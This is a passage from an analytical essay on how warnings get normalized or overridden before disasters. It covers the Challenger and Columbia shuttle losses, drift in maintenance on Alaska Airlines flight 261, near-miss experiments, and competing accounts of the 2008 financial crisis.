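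### The cold launch and the launch constraint

On 24 January 1985 a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then. Gas had blown past the primary O-ring in two field joints, and for the first time heat had reached a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, found the grease between the rings "blackened just like coal". A sealed ring erodes only where a jet of gas strikes it, but gas flowing past an unsealed ring erodes it much faster, so the ring has to seal before it loses too much material.

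Thiokol told Marshall that February that low temperature had made the leak more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. It also noted that the launch had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history. It concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". A few months later its engineers squeezed O-rings between metal plates and drew the plates apart at about the rate the joint opened. At 100°F the rubber kept contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

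That June Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inch and had never sealed, and gas had eaten into the secondary ring. In response, Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stood until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to think it wouldn't recur on the next flight. He then waived it for every flight, six times in a row before Challenger. When Rogers asked what a constraint meant, Mulloy said he had to "address" the problem at each review. Rogers asked, "Do you mean think about it?" and Mulloy said he meant presenting data to show that the latest damage was within past experience.

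Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he trusted the analysis of the field joint when the nozzle joint had burned far beyond what the analysis allowed. Mulloy replied that an older, weaker leak check had probably missed a nozzle ring that could not seal, and that the checks now ran at a higher pressure. He may have been right about that ring, but he was giving a new explanation for a result the model had ruled out, which allowed him to keep the model of the field joint.

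In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although a task force was still trying to solve it. Russell, who drafted the request, had heard that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old items off the list. When Rogers asked why he would close a problem he was still working on, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 the tracking system's staff marked the problem closed. Mulloy called the entry a clerical error, but because of it nobody flagged the launch constraint at the last reviews before Challenger flew.

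### Why the signals did not alarm people

In *System Effects*, Vaughan distinguishes three ways in which evidence of danger loses its force, all of which appear in the O-ring record. Signals may be mixed. After the burn of 1981, the field joints came back clean flight after flight, which suggested that the problem had gone away or been fixed. Signals may be weak because the circumstances look too unusual to recur, as with a launch after record cold in Florida. Signals may also become routine. By late 1985, a nozzle joint without damage was the exception, and engineers took a burned ring as a sign that the booster was behaving as usual. Vaughan adds that every shuttle mission had unexpected faults in many parts, so a fault alone was not a reason to stop.

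In her account, production pressure worked through NASA's culture more than through orders to cut corners. Keeping to the launch schedule helped NASA secure its annual funding from Congress. NASA always stopped flying to repair a problem that plainly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, but it kept to the schedule when the evidence was ambiguous and a thorough analysis would take time. At the August 1985 briefing at NASA headquarters, for example, the presenters called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and asked for faster work on a remedy, but advised that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime.

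The third part of her explanation is structural secrecy. Division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from those who could act on it, without anyone needing to hide it. Every launch went through a Flight Readiness Review in four tiers, from the contractor (Level IV) to the project managers at centres such as Marshall (Level III), the programme manager in Houston (Level II) and headquarters (Level I). Each tier relied on the engineering work of the one below and had a whole shuttle to consider. After the cold launch, Thiokol gave Marshall an 18-page analysis that mentioned temperature. Nine days later, the analysis presented at Level I was a single chart, which called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and left temperature out. The people who wrote the chart covered the matter briefly because they thought it was settled.

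NASA's safety staff could not correct this because their budget and authority came from the organization they were checking. An outside safety panel was more independent but rarely visited, and it heard about problems only if the engineers already considered them serious.

How much headquarters knew is still open to argument. Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings and differed only over how serious they were. Mulloy told the Commission much the same. But James Beggs, NASA's former administrator, said he had had no specific concerns about the joint, and John Young, the head of the astronaut office, called it "the secret seal". The Commission thought the August briefing had given headquarters enough detail to require a repair before the next flight. This is awkward for the idea of structural secrecy, since the information reached headquarters at least once and the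 shuttle still flew.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

By the evening before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. In a first telephone conference, at 5.45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers explained their worries about the seals to Marshall. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of the shuttle office at Marshall, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and advised telling Level II. But his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into, and decided not to tell Level II.

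The Presidential Commission reconstructed the second conference, which began at 8.45, from participants' testimony. Thiokol's engineers went through their charts, and Robert Lund, vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature in their experience. Boisjoly said that pushing a cold ring into the gap was like pushing in a brick rather than a sponge. Marshall staff pressed him to quantify the effect, but he could not. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a seal the previous October, at 75°F. George Hardy, deputy head of engineering at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April.

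Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went on arguing with sketches and photographs until they saw that they were making no progress. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked if anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

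Boisjoly testified that the meeting had reversed the usual rule, because his side had to prove that the launch was unsafe. Lund agreed and said that he had not noticed this at the time. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he told Rogers. Part of the difficulty was that the engineers and managers used charts that included only flights with seal damage, which were scattered between 53°F and 75°F without much pattern. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it counted three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or above, and damage on all four flights at 63°F or below. Statisticians have since re-analysed these figures.

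The objection did not go above Level III. At about 11.30 Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager at Level II, to say that bad weather at sea might delay recovery of the boosters. He did not mention the seals because he considered that question resolved at his own level. Aldrich and Jesse Moore, his superior at headquarters, had not known of the launch constraint either. According to the Presidential Commission, nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference.

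Challenger lifted off at 11.38 the next morning, when the air temperature was 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. A joint in the right-hand booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

### Whether the managers gambled

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous and had failed to prevent a predictable accident. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, called the decision-making "a kind of Russian roulette". Another common explanation was groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group keep their doubts to themselves. According to the magazine Astronomy, this was the dominant explanation until Vaughan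 published her book in 1996. Groupthink explains one bad meeting better than it explains five years of decisions in several organizations, where people argued quite freely.

Vaughan at first agreed with the Commission. She was looking for a case of organizational misconduct and expected to find, as she told Columbia Magazine, "amoral, calculating managers". In the National Archives she decided that the commissioners had misunderstood the language NASA's managers used. NASA had a written procedure for granting a waiver, with signatures, although the word suggests that someone has set a rule aside. She told Times Higher Education that she came to speak of "alleged" rule violations. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) has a chapter titled "Conformity and Tragedy". The managers believed that by following their rules they had done what safety required.

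Her argument is strong for the years 1981 to 1985. A week after the cold launch, Mulloy ordered a recap of every O-ring incident for a readiness review, which a manager who knew he was gambling would have had little reason to do. Engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had accepted the earlier flights, and Boisjoly described his data on the secondary seal as his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly. The Commission found that in January 1986 neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers seem to have thought the risk was critical.

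The last six months before the launch are harder for Vaughan to explain. In a memorandum of 31 July 1985, Boisjoly told Thiokol's management that they stood "in jeopardy of losing a flight". On 1 October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened a report on the seal task force with the word "HELP!", and by December he was telling colleagues that the company should not ship any more motors. These men no longer accepted the baseline. Vaughan argues that at the teleconference the engineers did not have the data to persuade managers who were used to deciding on data. This is accurate but incomplete. Marshall had not asked for this kind of proof before earlier launches, when the contractor had to show that the motor was ready. Marshall demanded it only from those who wanted to stop, and Lund reversed himself after his biggest customer had called his advice appalling. Normalization explains why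 Marshall found the objection so surprising, but it explains less well why Thiokol withdrew it.

There is also evidence that managers and engineers disagreed about the risk. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose one shuttle. The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, a rate of about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimates.

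The 24 successful flights could not settle whether the engineers or the managers were right about the risk. If each flight has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, as the engineers estimated, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.99^24, or about 79 per cent. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure, the probability is very nearly 100 per cent. The successes are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely on the managers' figure, which makes them very weak evidence for it. They are stronger evidence against a very unreliable booster, since a 1 in 10 chance of disaster would give only an 8 per cent probability of 24 safe flights. The flight record justified some confidence, but far less than the managers had.

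The gap Feynman found between managers' and engineers' estimates of the shuttle's risk suggests that managers believed in its safety more than the agency as a whole did. It doesn't show that managers gambled knowingly, since people who believe the risk is 1 in 100,000 don't think they are gambling. The engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100, but they objected to flying only when it was cold.

### Columbia

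On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Foam had also come off on earlier flights, and for years NASA's engineers had judged it safe to fly with. A few days after the accident the programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a similar piece at a press conference, doubted that foam had caused the accident, and said, "We were comfortable with it."

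The loss of Columbia suggests that Challenger was not just the work of a few reckless managers. After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible. It also reviewed every item on its critical list, built systems to track anomalies over time, brought engineers and astronauts into the final reviews, and set up a safety office at headquarters. But the office never received the direct authority that the Commission had asked for. Each NASA centre kept its own safety staff, funded by the activities they oversaw. Other reforms eroded, which Vaughan attributes partly to budget decisions by the White House and Congress. The board that investigated Columbia found few differences between the organizational causes of the two accidents.

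This is good evidence that the causes were organizational and persisted as the people changed, and some evidence for Vaughan's account of how those causes worked. It isn't an independent test of her theory, because she worked for the board as a researcher and writer, and the board had her book available when it made the comparison.

### Rasmussen's boundaries and Dekker's drift

Normalization describes how people come to accept each step, but it does not explain why the steps tend to go toward danger. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed a general answer in the 1990s. He pictured everyday work as a point moving within three boundaries: economic failure, more work than staff can bear, and unsafe work. Managers steer away from the economic boundary by asking for more with less, and staff steer away from the workload boundary by finding easier ways to do the job. Both movements push the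 work toward the safety boundary.

People feel pressure to reduce cost and workload every day, but they usually can't see the safety boundary until they cross it. Organizations therefore set an official limit some way inside the real one. Staff who cross the official limit find that no accident follows, because they are still inside the real limit, and the margin shrinks as a result. Safety campaigns counteract this, but only as long as somebody keeps them up.

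*Why we need new accident models*, by Dekker, calls this movement drift into failure and traces it in the loss of Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. The angle of the aircraft's horizontal tail depended on a nut that travelled up and down a threaded rod, the jackscrew. Without grease, the thread in the nut wears away, and if the thread fails, the pilots can no longer control the aircraft's pitch. When the type first flew in the 1960s, the manufacturer recommended greasing the jackscrew every 300 to 350 flight hours. After early reports of unexpected wear, it also recommended measuring the play between nut and screw every 3,600 hours. The intervals at the airline then lengthened as follows.

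| Year | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | about 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | about 6,400 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

Most of these changes resulted from decisions about things other than the jackscrew. When the airline lengthened the interval between its general maintenance checks, the interval between greasings grew too. In 1996 the airline moved greasing to a separate task card that called for it every eight months, with no limit on flight hours. No change was large or broke a rule, and the regulator agreed to the longer intervals between wear checks. At the aircraft's last wear check, in 1997, mechanics measured 0.040 inch of play, the permitted maximum. They measured again, got a lower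 figure, and released the aircraft without replacing anything.

Dekker concludes that incident reports may give little warning in very safe industries, because normal work precedes accidents. Mechanics greased the jackscrew at night, through two small access panels, from the basket of a lift truck, sometimes in the rain. They had no reason to report what they did every time. Nobody required them to record the wear they measured, and the manufacturer had not asked for the figures. NASA, unlike the airline, had plenty of measurements.

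Investigators who examined the recovered jackscrew found no sign that anyone had greased it adequately at the previous service, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. A missed greasing is an ordinary maintenance failure rather than drift. But on a 350-hour schedule, one missed greasing leaves the part without fresh grease for 700 hours, and drift had lengthened the schedule so much that the same mistake could leave a gap seven times as long.

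### Near misses in experiments

Case histories cannot show that surviving a danger makes people more willing to risk it again, because there is no record of how NASA and the airline would have acted without their lucky escapes. Experiments can keep the danger the same and vary only what happened before. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University published several such experiments in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008).

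They found that people who knew of earlier lucky escapes chose to take the risk more often than people who did not. Knowing of these escapes might persuade people that the danger is smaller than they had thought, as happened to the engineers in Vaughan's account, or it might only make them more comfortable with a danger they still rate the same. Both effects may have been at work at NASA, but it would be hard to tell them apart from the documents, since an official would sign the form calling the risk acceptable in either case. An experiment also can't show how long the effect lasts in people who are responsible for other people's lives.

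### Whether safe organizations drift too

All organizations are short of money and time, and adjust their rules to what seems to work. If drift is everywhere, finding it in the history of an accident explains little. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) extend Vaughan's idea to AI laboratories, but acknowledge that their cases show how the process works, "not how often they end in failure". They also cite a 2023 review by Sedlar and colleagues of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector. They take this as a sign that normalization occurs in any organization that manages risk under competition. It is at least as good a sign that normalization alone does not distinguish organizations that have disasters from the rest, since most hospitals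 and railways are not about to have one.

Charles Perrow observed, in a passage that Bills and colleagues reproduce, that investigators study the systems that broke down and leave out similar ones that kept working. Vaughan's own evidence includes faults that did not lead to disaster. If the shuttle had unexpected faults in many parts on every mission, NASA must have accepted a great many of them, two of which destroyed a vehicle. A critic could say that NASA's ordinary way of handling faults was usually adequate.

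Defenders of the theory can accept this. In Rasmussen's account, the pressures act on everyone, and an organization stays safe by resisting them strongly enough. But defenders then have to specify what that resistance looks like before an accident, or the theory will fit any outcome. Organizations also learn by adjusting rules in light of experience. An airline that greases a part less often after studying its wear is using evidence about the part. Alaska Airlines did not keep the wear measurements, so it knew only that its aircraft kept landing safely.

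NASA had the evidence, and the relevant sign is how reviewers responded when a measurement contradicted a prediction. In 1984 they had accepted burned seals because analysis predicted at most 0.090 inch of damage, a figure Thiokol later revised down to 0.070 inch. On 2 July 1985 headquarters reviewed the nozzle ring that had lost 0.171 inch. The presenters attributed the burn to the leak check and proposed a higher pressure to fix it, but did not mention that the loss was more than twice the maximum their model allowed.

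## The view that warnings are known and overridden

Vaughan expected the archives to show that NASA's managers had been calculating, but she concluded that they had been sincere. Perrow studied the 2008 financial crisis and concluded the opposite about the people who ran American finance. In his view, people with the power to stop a dangerous build-up understand enough to act, but they carry on because they would lose money, market share or office by stopping. They can do this without wanting a disaster, as long as they gain soon and expect others to bear most of the losses.

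Perrow made his name with the theory that some accidents come from the way a system is built and not from anyone's misconduct, but when other sociologists applied it to the financial crisis, he told them it did not fit. In *The meltdown was not an accident*, Perrow (2010) agreed that finance had become complex and tightly coupled, so that trouble in one firm reached others before anyone could step in. But he held that these features "only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive". He argued that financial elites were not victims of their own faith in free markets but had crafted it to serve personal ends, "fully aware that this could harm their firms, clients, and the public". He suggested calling this "knowing malfeasance", in a passage that the economics website Econlib reproduces.

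Perrow thought about regulators in the same way. *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019), a post about his work on the blog Understanding Society, reports his view that powerful industries capture the agencies that are supposed to oversee them, through the White House or by lobbying Congress.

This view is harder to prove than Turner's or Vaughan's because it depends on what people privately understood. A warning must have reached someone who could act, and that person must have understood it and carried on because of the cost of stopping. Most of the evidence comes from an official inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which interviewed more than 700 witnesses and reviewed millions of pages of documents. The majority, six Democratic appointees, concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that people in charge had ignored the warning signs. The four Republican appointees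 dissented.

### How debt turned falling prices into a run

Before the crisis, mortgage lenders usually sold their loans to banks, which pooled thousands of them and sold investors shares of the payments, a process called securitization. Investors bought these securities because rating agencies, which grade debt for safety, had given most of them the top grade, triple-A.

Household debt was the first thing to make the system vulnerable. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, American mortgage debt almost doubled between 2001 and 2007, and the average per household rose by more than 63 per cent, to $149,500, while wages barely moved. Economists now use rapid credit growth as a warning indicator. Risky loans grew much faster than the total. According to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, new home-equity loans and loans to borrowers with weak or poorly documented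 finances rose from $330 billion in 2001 to almost $1.1 trillion in 2004, or from 15 to 37 per cent of new home lending.

Many subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) charged a low interest rate for two years and a higher one after that. Borrowers who could not afford the higher rate could refinance if their house had gained value. Rising house prices therefore kept defaults low, which made bad lending look sound. Once prices stopped rising, these borrowers could no longer refinance, and defaults rose at the same time on loans made in several different years.

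The banks' own borrowing magnified the losses. At the end of 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns had $384 billion of liabilities and $12 billion of capital, or about $33 of assets for each dollar of capital. By one measure, some of its competitors reached 40 to 1, a ratio at which a fall of less than 3 per cent in the value of a firm's assets wipes out its capital. Much smaller falls can force a bank to sell. If Bear's assets had lost 1 per cent of their value, about $4 billion, it would have lost a third of its capital. To return to its old ratio without raising new capital, it would have had to sell about $127 billion of assets, nearly a third of its total. When several banks sell the same securities at once, the price drops and each bank's sales deepen the others' losses. It isn't certain how much this happened. Some of the officials interviewed by the GAO, the US government's audit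 office, had seen such spirals, but others generally had not.

Short-term funding could bring a bank down within days. Bear was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight, largely through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a bank sells a bond and promises to buy it back, often the next day, for slightly more, which is in effect a loan secured by the bond. Some of the lenders were money market funds, which take savers' cash much as banks do but had no government deposit insurance. Insured depositors have little reason to withdraw their money on a rumour, but a repo lender who had doubts about Bear could get out by declining to renew the loan the next morning, and did best to do so before the other lenders did. A fall in house prices could therefore destroy a bank that still had some capital, because its lenders left as soon as they were unsure how much it had.

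### Warnings from 1994 to 2005

Congress gave the Federal Reserve power to act against abusive mortgages more than a decade before the crisis. The Fed made little use of it, according to Federal Reserve History's *Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994* (2024). The Act restricted only the most expensive refinancing and home-improvement loans, but it also directed the Fed to write rules against loans it considered unfair, deceptive or abusive. Over the next decade the practices that had prompted the Act spread, mostly in loans priced below its threshold.

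The housing department wanted to lower the interest-rate and fee thresholds so that the Act would cover more loans, but the Fed did not back this in their joint report to Congress, as National Mortgage News' *Regulators Unveil TILA RESPA Reforms* reported. In December 2001 the Fed lowered the interest-rate threshold as far as the law allowed. National Mortgage News' *Gramlich Explains Fed HOEPA Move* reported that the Fed expected coverage to rise from 9 to 26 per cent of subprime loans. But at the peak, in 2005, the Act covered about 36,000 loans, fewer than one in 200 of that year's refinancing and home-improvement loans. By then, subprime lending made up about a fifth of all new mortgages. The Fed issued a rule meant to cover the whole subprime market in July 2008, when that market was much smaller.

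Fed officials had reasons for not writing new rules. Alan Greenspan, the chairman until 2006, told the inquiry that rules without enforcement would achieve little, since many subprime lenders were not banks and nobody examined them regularly. Officials also feared that new rules would cut off credit to poorer borrowers and that abusive lenders would find ways round them. The fear about credit was sincere at least in part, since a Fed governor had told Congress in 1993, years before there was a boom to protect, that the bill might discourage lending. Ben Bernanke, who succeeded Greenspan, shared these doubts at the time and later wrote that the story "isn't uplifting".

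None of these officials stood to lose money by regulating mortgages, so the argument that financial interests led them to override warnings has to rest on political influence, for which there is a good deal of evidence. The financial sector spent $2.7 billion on reported federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008, and its employees and political committees gave more than $1 billion to campaigns. Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the securities markets, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that lobbyists mobilized as soon as word of a proposed rule got out. Banks could also choose among supervisors, and one of these, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. Its director once posed for a photograph in which officials and banking representatives attacked a stack of regulations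 with a chainsaw and pruning shears. The photograph is fair evidence that the regulators sided with the industry, but they would have posed for it just as willingly if they believed the regulations were harmful.

The clearest case of an overridden warning concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a bond. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who ran the agency that regulated futures trading, asked publicly whether privately traded derivatives needed more oversight. Greenspan, Levitt and the Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, opposed her. In 2000 Congress barred federal and state agencies from regulating most of these contracts. The market then grew to $673 trillion in face value. Born later sat on the inquiry and signed the majority report, so she was partly judging her own dispute.

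In September 2004 Chris Swecker, the FBI's head of criminal investigations, warned that mortgage fraud could become "an epidemic". Banks and mortgage companies had filed more than 12,100 reports of suspicious activity in nine months, against 4,220 in all of 2001, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Mortgage Fraud Surges Since 2001, FBI Reports" (2004). Swecker told reporters that the FBI thought it could prevent a problem as big as the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, when hundreds of small lenders failed. A later *Los Angeles Times* article, "FBI saw threat of loan crisis", cited sources who said that he and his colleagues had asked for more help and received less. In 2007 about 100 agents were working on mortgage fraud, a tenth of the number who had investigated bank fraud during the savings-and-loan crisis.

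The FBI had moved agents to counter-terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, under pressure from the White House and Congress, so its warning was overridden mainly by another public duty. The lenders fit Perrow's description better. The head of the FBI's financial crimes section recalled that "nobody wanted to listen" when officials approached mortgage companies about the fraud. The companies were making money and had little incentive to cooperate.

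In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented a paper at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* warned that fund managers' pay encouraged them to take risks that bring steady returns in most years and a severe loss in a rare one. It also encouraged them to take the same risks as their competitors, since managers are rarely fired for losing money when everyone else does. Rajan added that banks might stop lending to each other in a crisis. The audience included some of the most powerful people in finance, and several disputed his argument on the spot. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called its premise largely misguided. These critics heard the warning, but they seem to have disbelieved it rather than understood the risk and decided to take it.

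### From falling house prices to Lehman

House prices peaked nationally in 2006. According to the housing department, HUD, by mid-2007 the share of mortgages seriously in arrears or entering foreclosure was the highest since the survey began in the late 1970s, and a year later it was more than double the old record.

In June 2007 two Bear Stearns hedge funds that held mortgage securities collapsed. Fed officials discussed the case and thought the funds "relatively unique", according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, although many other funds carried the same risks. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds because it could no longer price the American mortgage securities in them. Banks became reluctant to lend to each other, and the European Central Bank lent them about €95 billion that day. Through the summer Bernanke and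 the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, assured the public that the trouble in subprime mortgages was contained.

Bear had paid off the lenders to one of its failed funds and taken about $1.6 billion of subprime assets onto its own books. These contributed to a $1.9 billion write-down in November, according to the inquiry's report, as excerpted by Crane Data, a publisher on money funds. Yet Vanity Fair (2008) describes Bear's finance chief, Sam Molinaro, driving to work the following March and thinking he could see the first signs of recovery. Days before the firm fell, the SEC's chairman expressed "comfort about the capital cushions" at the big investment banks.

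On 13 March 2008 Bear Stearns told the New York Fed that many of its repo lenders would probably not renew the next day, and that without help it would have to file for bankruptcy in the morning. The New York Fed lent it $12.9 billion overnight, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*, and JPMorgan Chase bought the firm over the weekend with about $30 billion of support from the New York Fed. Bear had earlier moved some of its borrowing from unsecured loans into repos because bankers considered repos a safe and durable source of funds. This seems at odds with the view that its managers were knowingly gambling, since they had tried to make their funding safer, even though they ended up dependent on lenders who could leave overnight.

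The acute phase was at its worst that September. Lehman Brothers held real estate assets worth more than four times its capital. The government declined to rescue it, and it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day the government rescued the insurer AIG, which had sold investors $79 billion of protection against losses on mortgage securities without having to set aside capital to pay for it. The rescue eventually committed more than $180 billion. A money market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer repay its savers in full, and investors pulled hundreds of billions of dollars out of similar funds. The extra interest that banks charged each other for the risk of default had risen after August 2007 and now peaked.

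### Whether the people in charge understood

Some of the documents support Perrow strongly. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that executives at Countrywide, the largest American mortgage lender, recognized in 2003 that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences". Less than a year later they wrote that certain loans might bring "financial and reputational catastrophe" on the company, but they kept making them. Banks that bought loans for securitization hired a firm, Clayton, to check samples. Between January 2006 and June 2007 Clayton rejected 28 per cent of the loans it reviewed, and banks accepted 39 per cent of those anyway, or about one in nine of all the loans reviewed, according to the commission. The prospectuses that the commission read did not disclose the rejected loans to investors.

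The rating agencies also had a financial interest in giving high ratings, because the banks that created the securities paid for them. Moody's, one of the three main agencies, would have lost business to the other two if it had been stricter. It rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007, and later downgraded 83 per cent of those it had rated triple-A in 2006.

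But the same inquiry collected much evidence that senior executives did not know what their firms owned. Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, testified that he would have seen no reason to look closely at $40 billion of highly rated mortgage bonds. AIG's senior managers did not know the terms of the firm's own contracts. Merrill Lynch's senior managers were surprised to learn that the firm held $55 billion of supposedly super-safe securities that were losing billions. A banker who knowingly sells bad mortgages to strangers would not normally keep so many of them. The firms seem to have known that many of the loans were bad but believed that the triple-A layers they kept would survive the losses.

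Economists have tried to infer what insiders believed from how they handled their own money. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, calculated that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman took out a total of about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales from 2000 to 2008. They lost a great deal when their firms collapsed, but they had still profited from the years of risk. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, examined the house purchases of mid-level managers who worked in securitization. If these managers had known that prices were about to fall, they could have sold or waited. On average they did neither, and some groups bought more. This is good evidence against the claim that most insiders saw the crash coming. It is weaker evidence about chief executives, whom the sample did not represent,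 and it doesn't address whether firms knew how bad particular loans were.

Perrow's charge is therefore best supported for individual loans and rules. People knew they were passing on defective mortgages or blocking a regulation, and they knew it was profitable. There is much less evidence that anyone with authority understood that these acts could bring down the whole system, and the inquiry found that senior officials did not. Its majority wrote both that leaders had ignored warnings and that regulators thought risk had been diversified when it had been concentrated.

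### The dissents and the system-accident reading

Peter Wallison, one of the four dissenters, blamed the crisis on the government's housing policy, which he thought had pushed lenders to lower their standards, especially through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government had created these two companies, which bought and guaranteed mortgages. By the end of 2007 they had $75 of loans and guarantees for every dollar of capital. In RealClearMarkets' *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (2011), he complained that the majority had written a narrative instead of explaining the causes. The majority had already argued that the two companies followed Wall Street into risky mortgages rather than led it there, and every other commissioner rejected Wallison's position, according to HuffPost's *Non-Partisan FCIC Report Draws Partisan Dissent*.

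The other dissent is a greater threat to Perrow's argument. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas named ten causes, beginning with a worldwide credit bubble. Thomas, the vice chairman, told the House Financial Services Committee that the crisis was at its core a global panic that began when large and medium-sized institutions in America and Europe suffered the same housing losses together. In a line quoted by Courthouse News, the three commissioners wrote, "When everything is important, nothing is," objecting that the majority had listed everything that went wrong without separating the causes from the rest.

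The best argument in the Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas dissent is the comparison with Europe. If credit bubbles grew in countries with other regulators and other lobbies, American lobbying cannot be the whole explanation. It could still explain why American lending was so bad and why so much of the loss started in the United States. In a newspaper article, the dissent became a rebuttal of a story in which greedy bankers "knowingly manipulated" the system. That story is close to what Perrow wrote, but it is a harsher charge than the majority's report makes.

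The sociologists who disagreed with Perrow published in the same collection as he did. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (2010) treats the unusually high mortgage defaults as the failure of one component, which spread because the financial sector was complex and tightly coupled. *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009* (2010) traces the complexity and coupling to political, regulatory and organizational decisions of the 1990s, and recommends keeping finance complex but loosening the coupling. This second account is compatible with Perrow's political explanation, because people with interests made those decisions, but it disagrees with him about whether they knew what they were building. Its remedy also differs from his, because cutting overnight borrowing would make a run less likely even if every banker were honest.

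### A run that insiders could not date

Gary Gorton, a Yale economist who had consulted for AIG, argues that the crisis was a bank panic like those common in nineteenth-century America, except that this time the run came from firms in the repo market. His book *Misunderstanding Financial Crises* (2012) is subtitled "Why We Don't See Them Coming".

In his account, a firm that lent overnight against a triple-A bond had not needed to study the mortgages behind it. When subprime losses appeared, nobody could tell quickly which bonds contained them, so lenders became suspicious of all such bonds, including those with no subprime loans behind them. They protected themselves by lending less against each bond. The gap between a bond's value and the loan is called the haircut. If the haircut rises from zero to 20 per cent, a bank that had borrowed $100 against $100 of bonds can borrow only $80 and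 must sell something to raise the other $20. In *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (2012), Gorton and Andrew Metrick found that average haircuts on the kinds of bond they tracked rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly half the bond's value in late 2008.

On Gorton's account, an insider could have known that subprime loans were bad without being able to say when, or whether, a panic would come. The timing depended on when lenders would begin to doubt that other lenders would keep lending, and no document inside a bank recorded that. This would also explain why informed people didn't simply get out. But it does little to excuse the banks, because a firm that must renew $70 billion of loans every morning is exposed to a run on any morning, and its managers can know this without knowing the date.

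Uncertainty about the date also helped make ignoring the danger profitable. A bank that left the mortgage business in 2004 would have given up two or three years of profits, and its shareholders would have seen only that competitors were earning more. Prince told the Financial Times in July 2007, a few weeks before the funds froze, that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He knew that the lending would stop at some point, whereas the managers at Aberfan did not know that their tip would slide. Even so, he later testified that the mortgage securities would not have caught his attention.

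### A build-up spread over many firms

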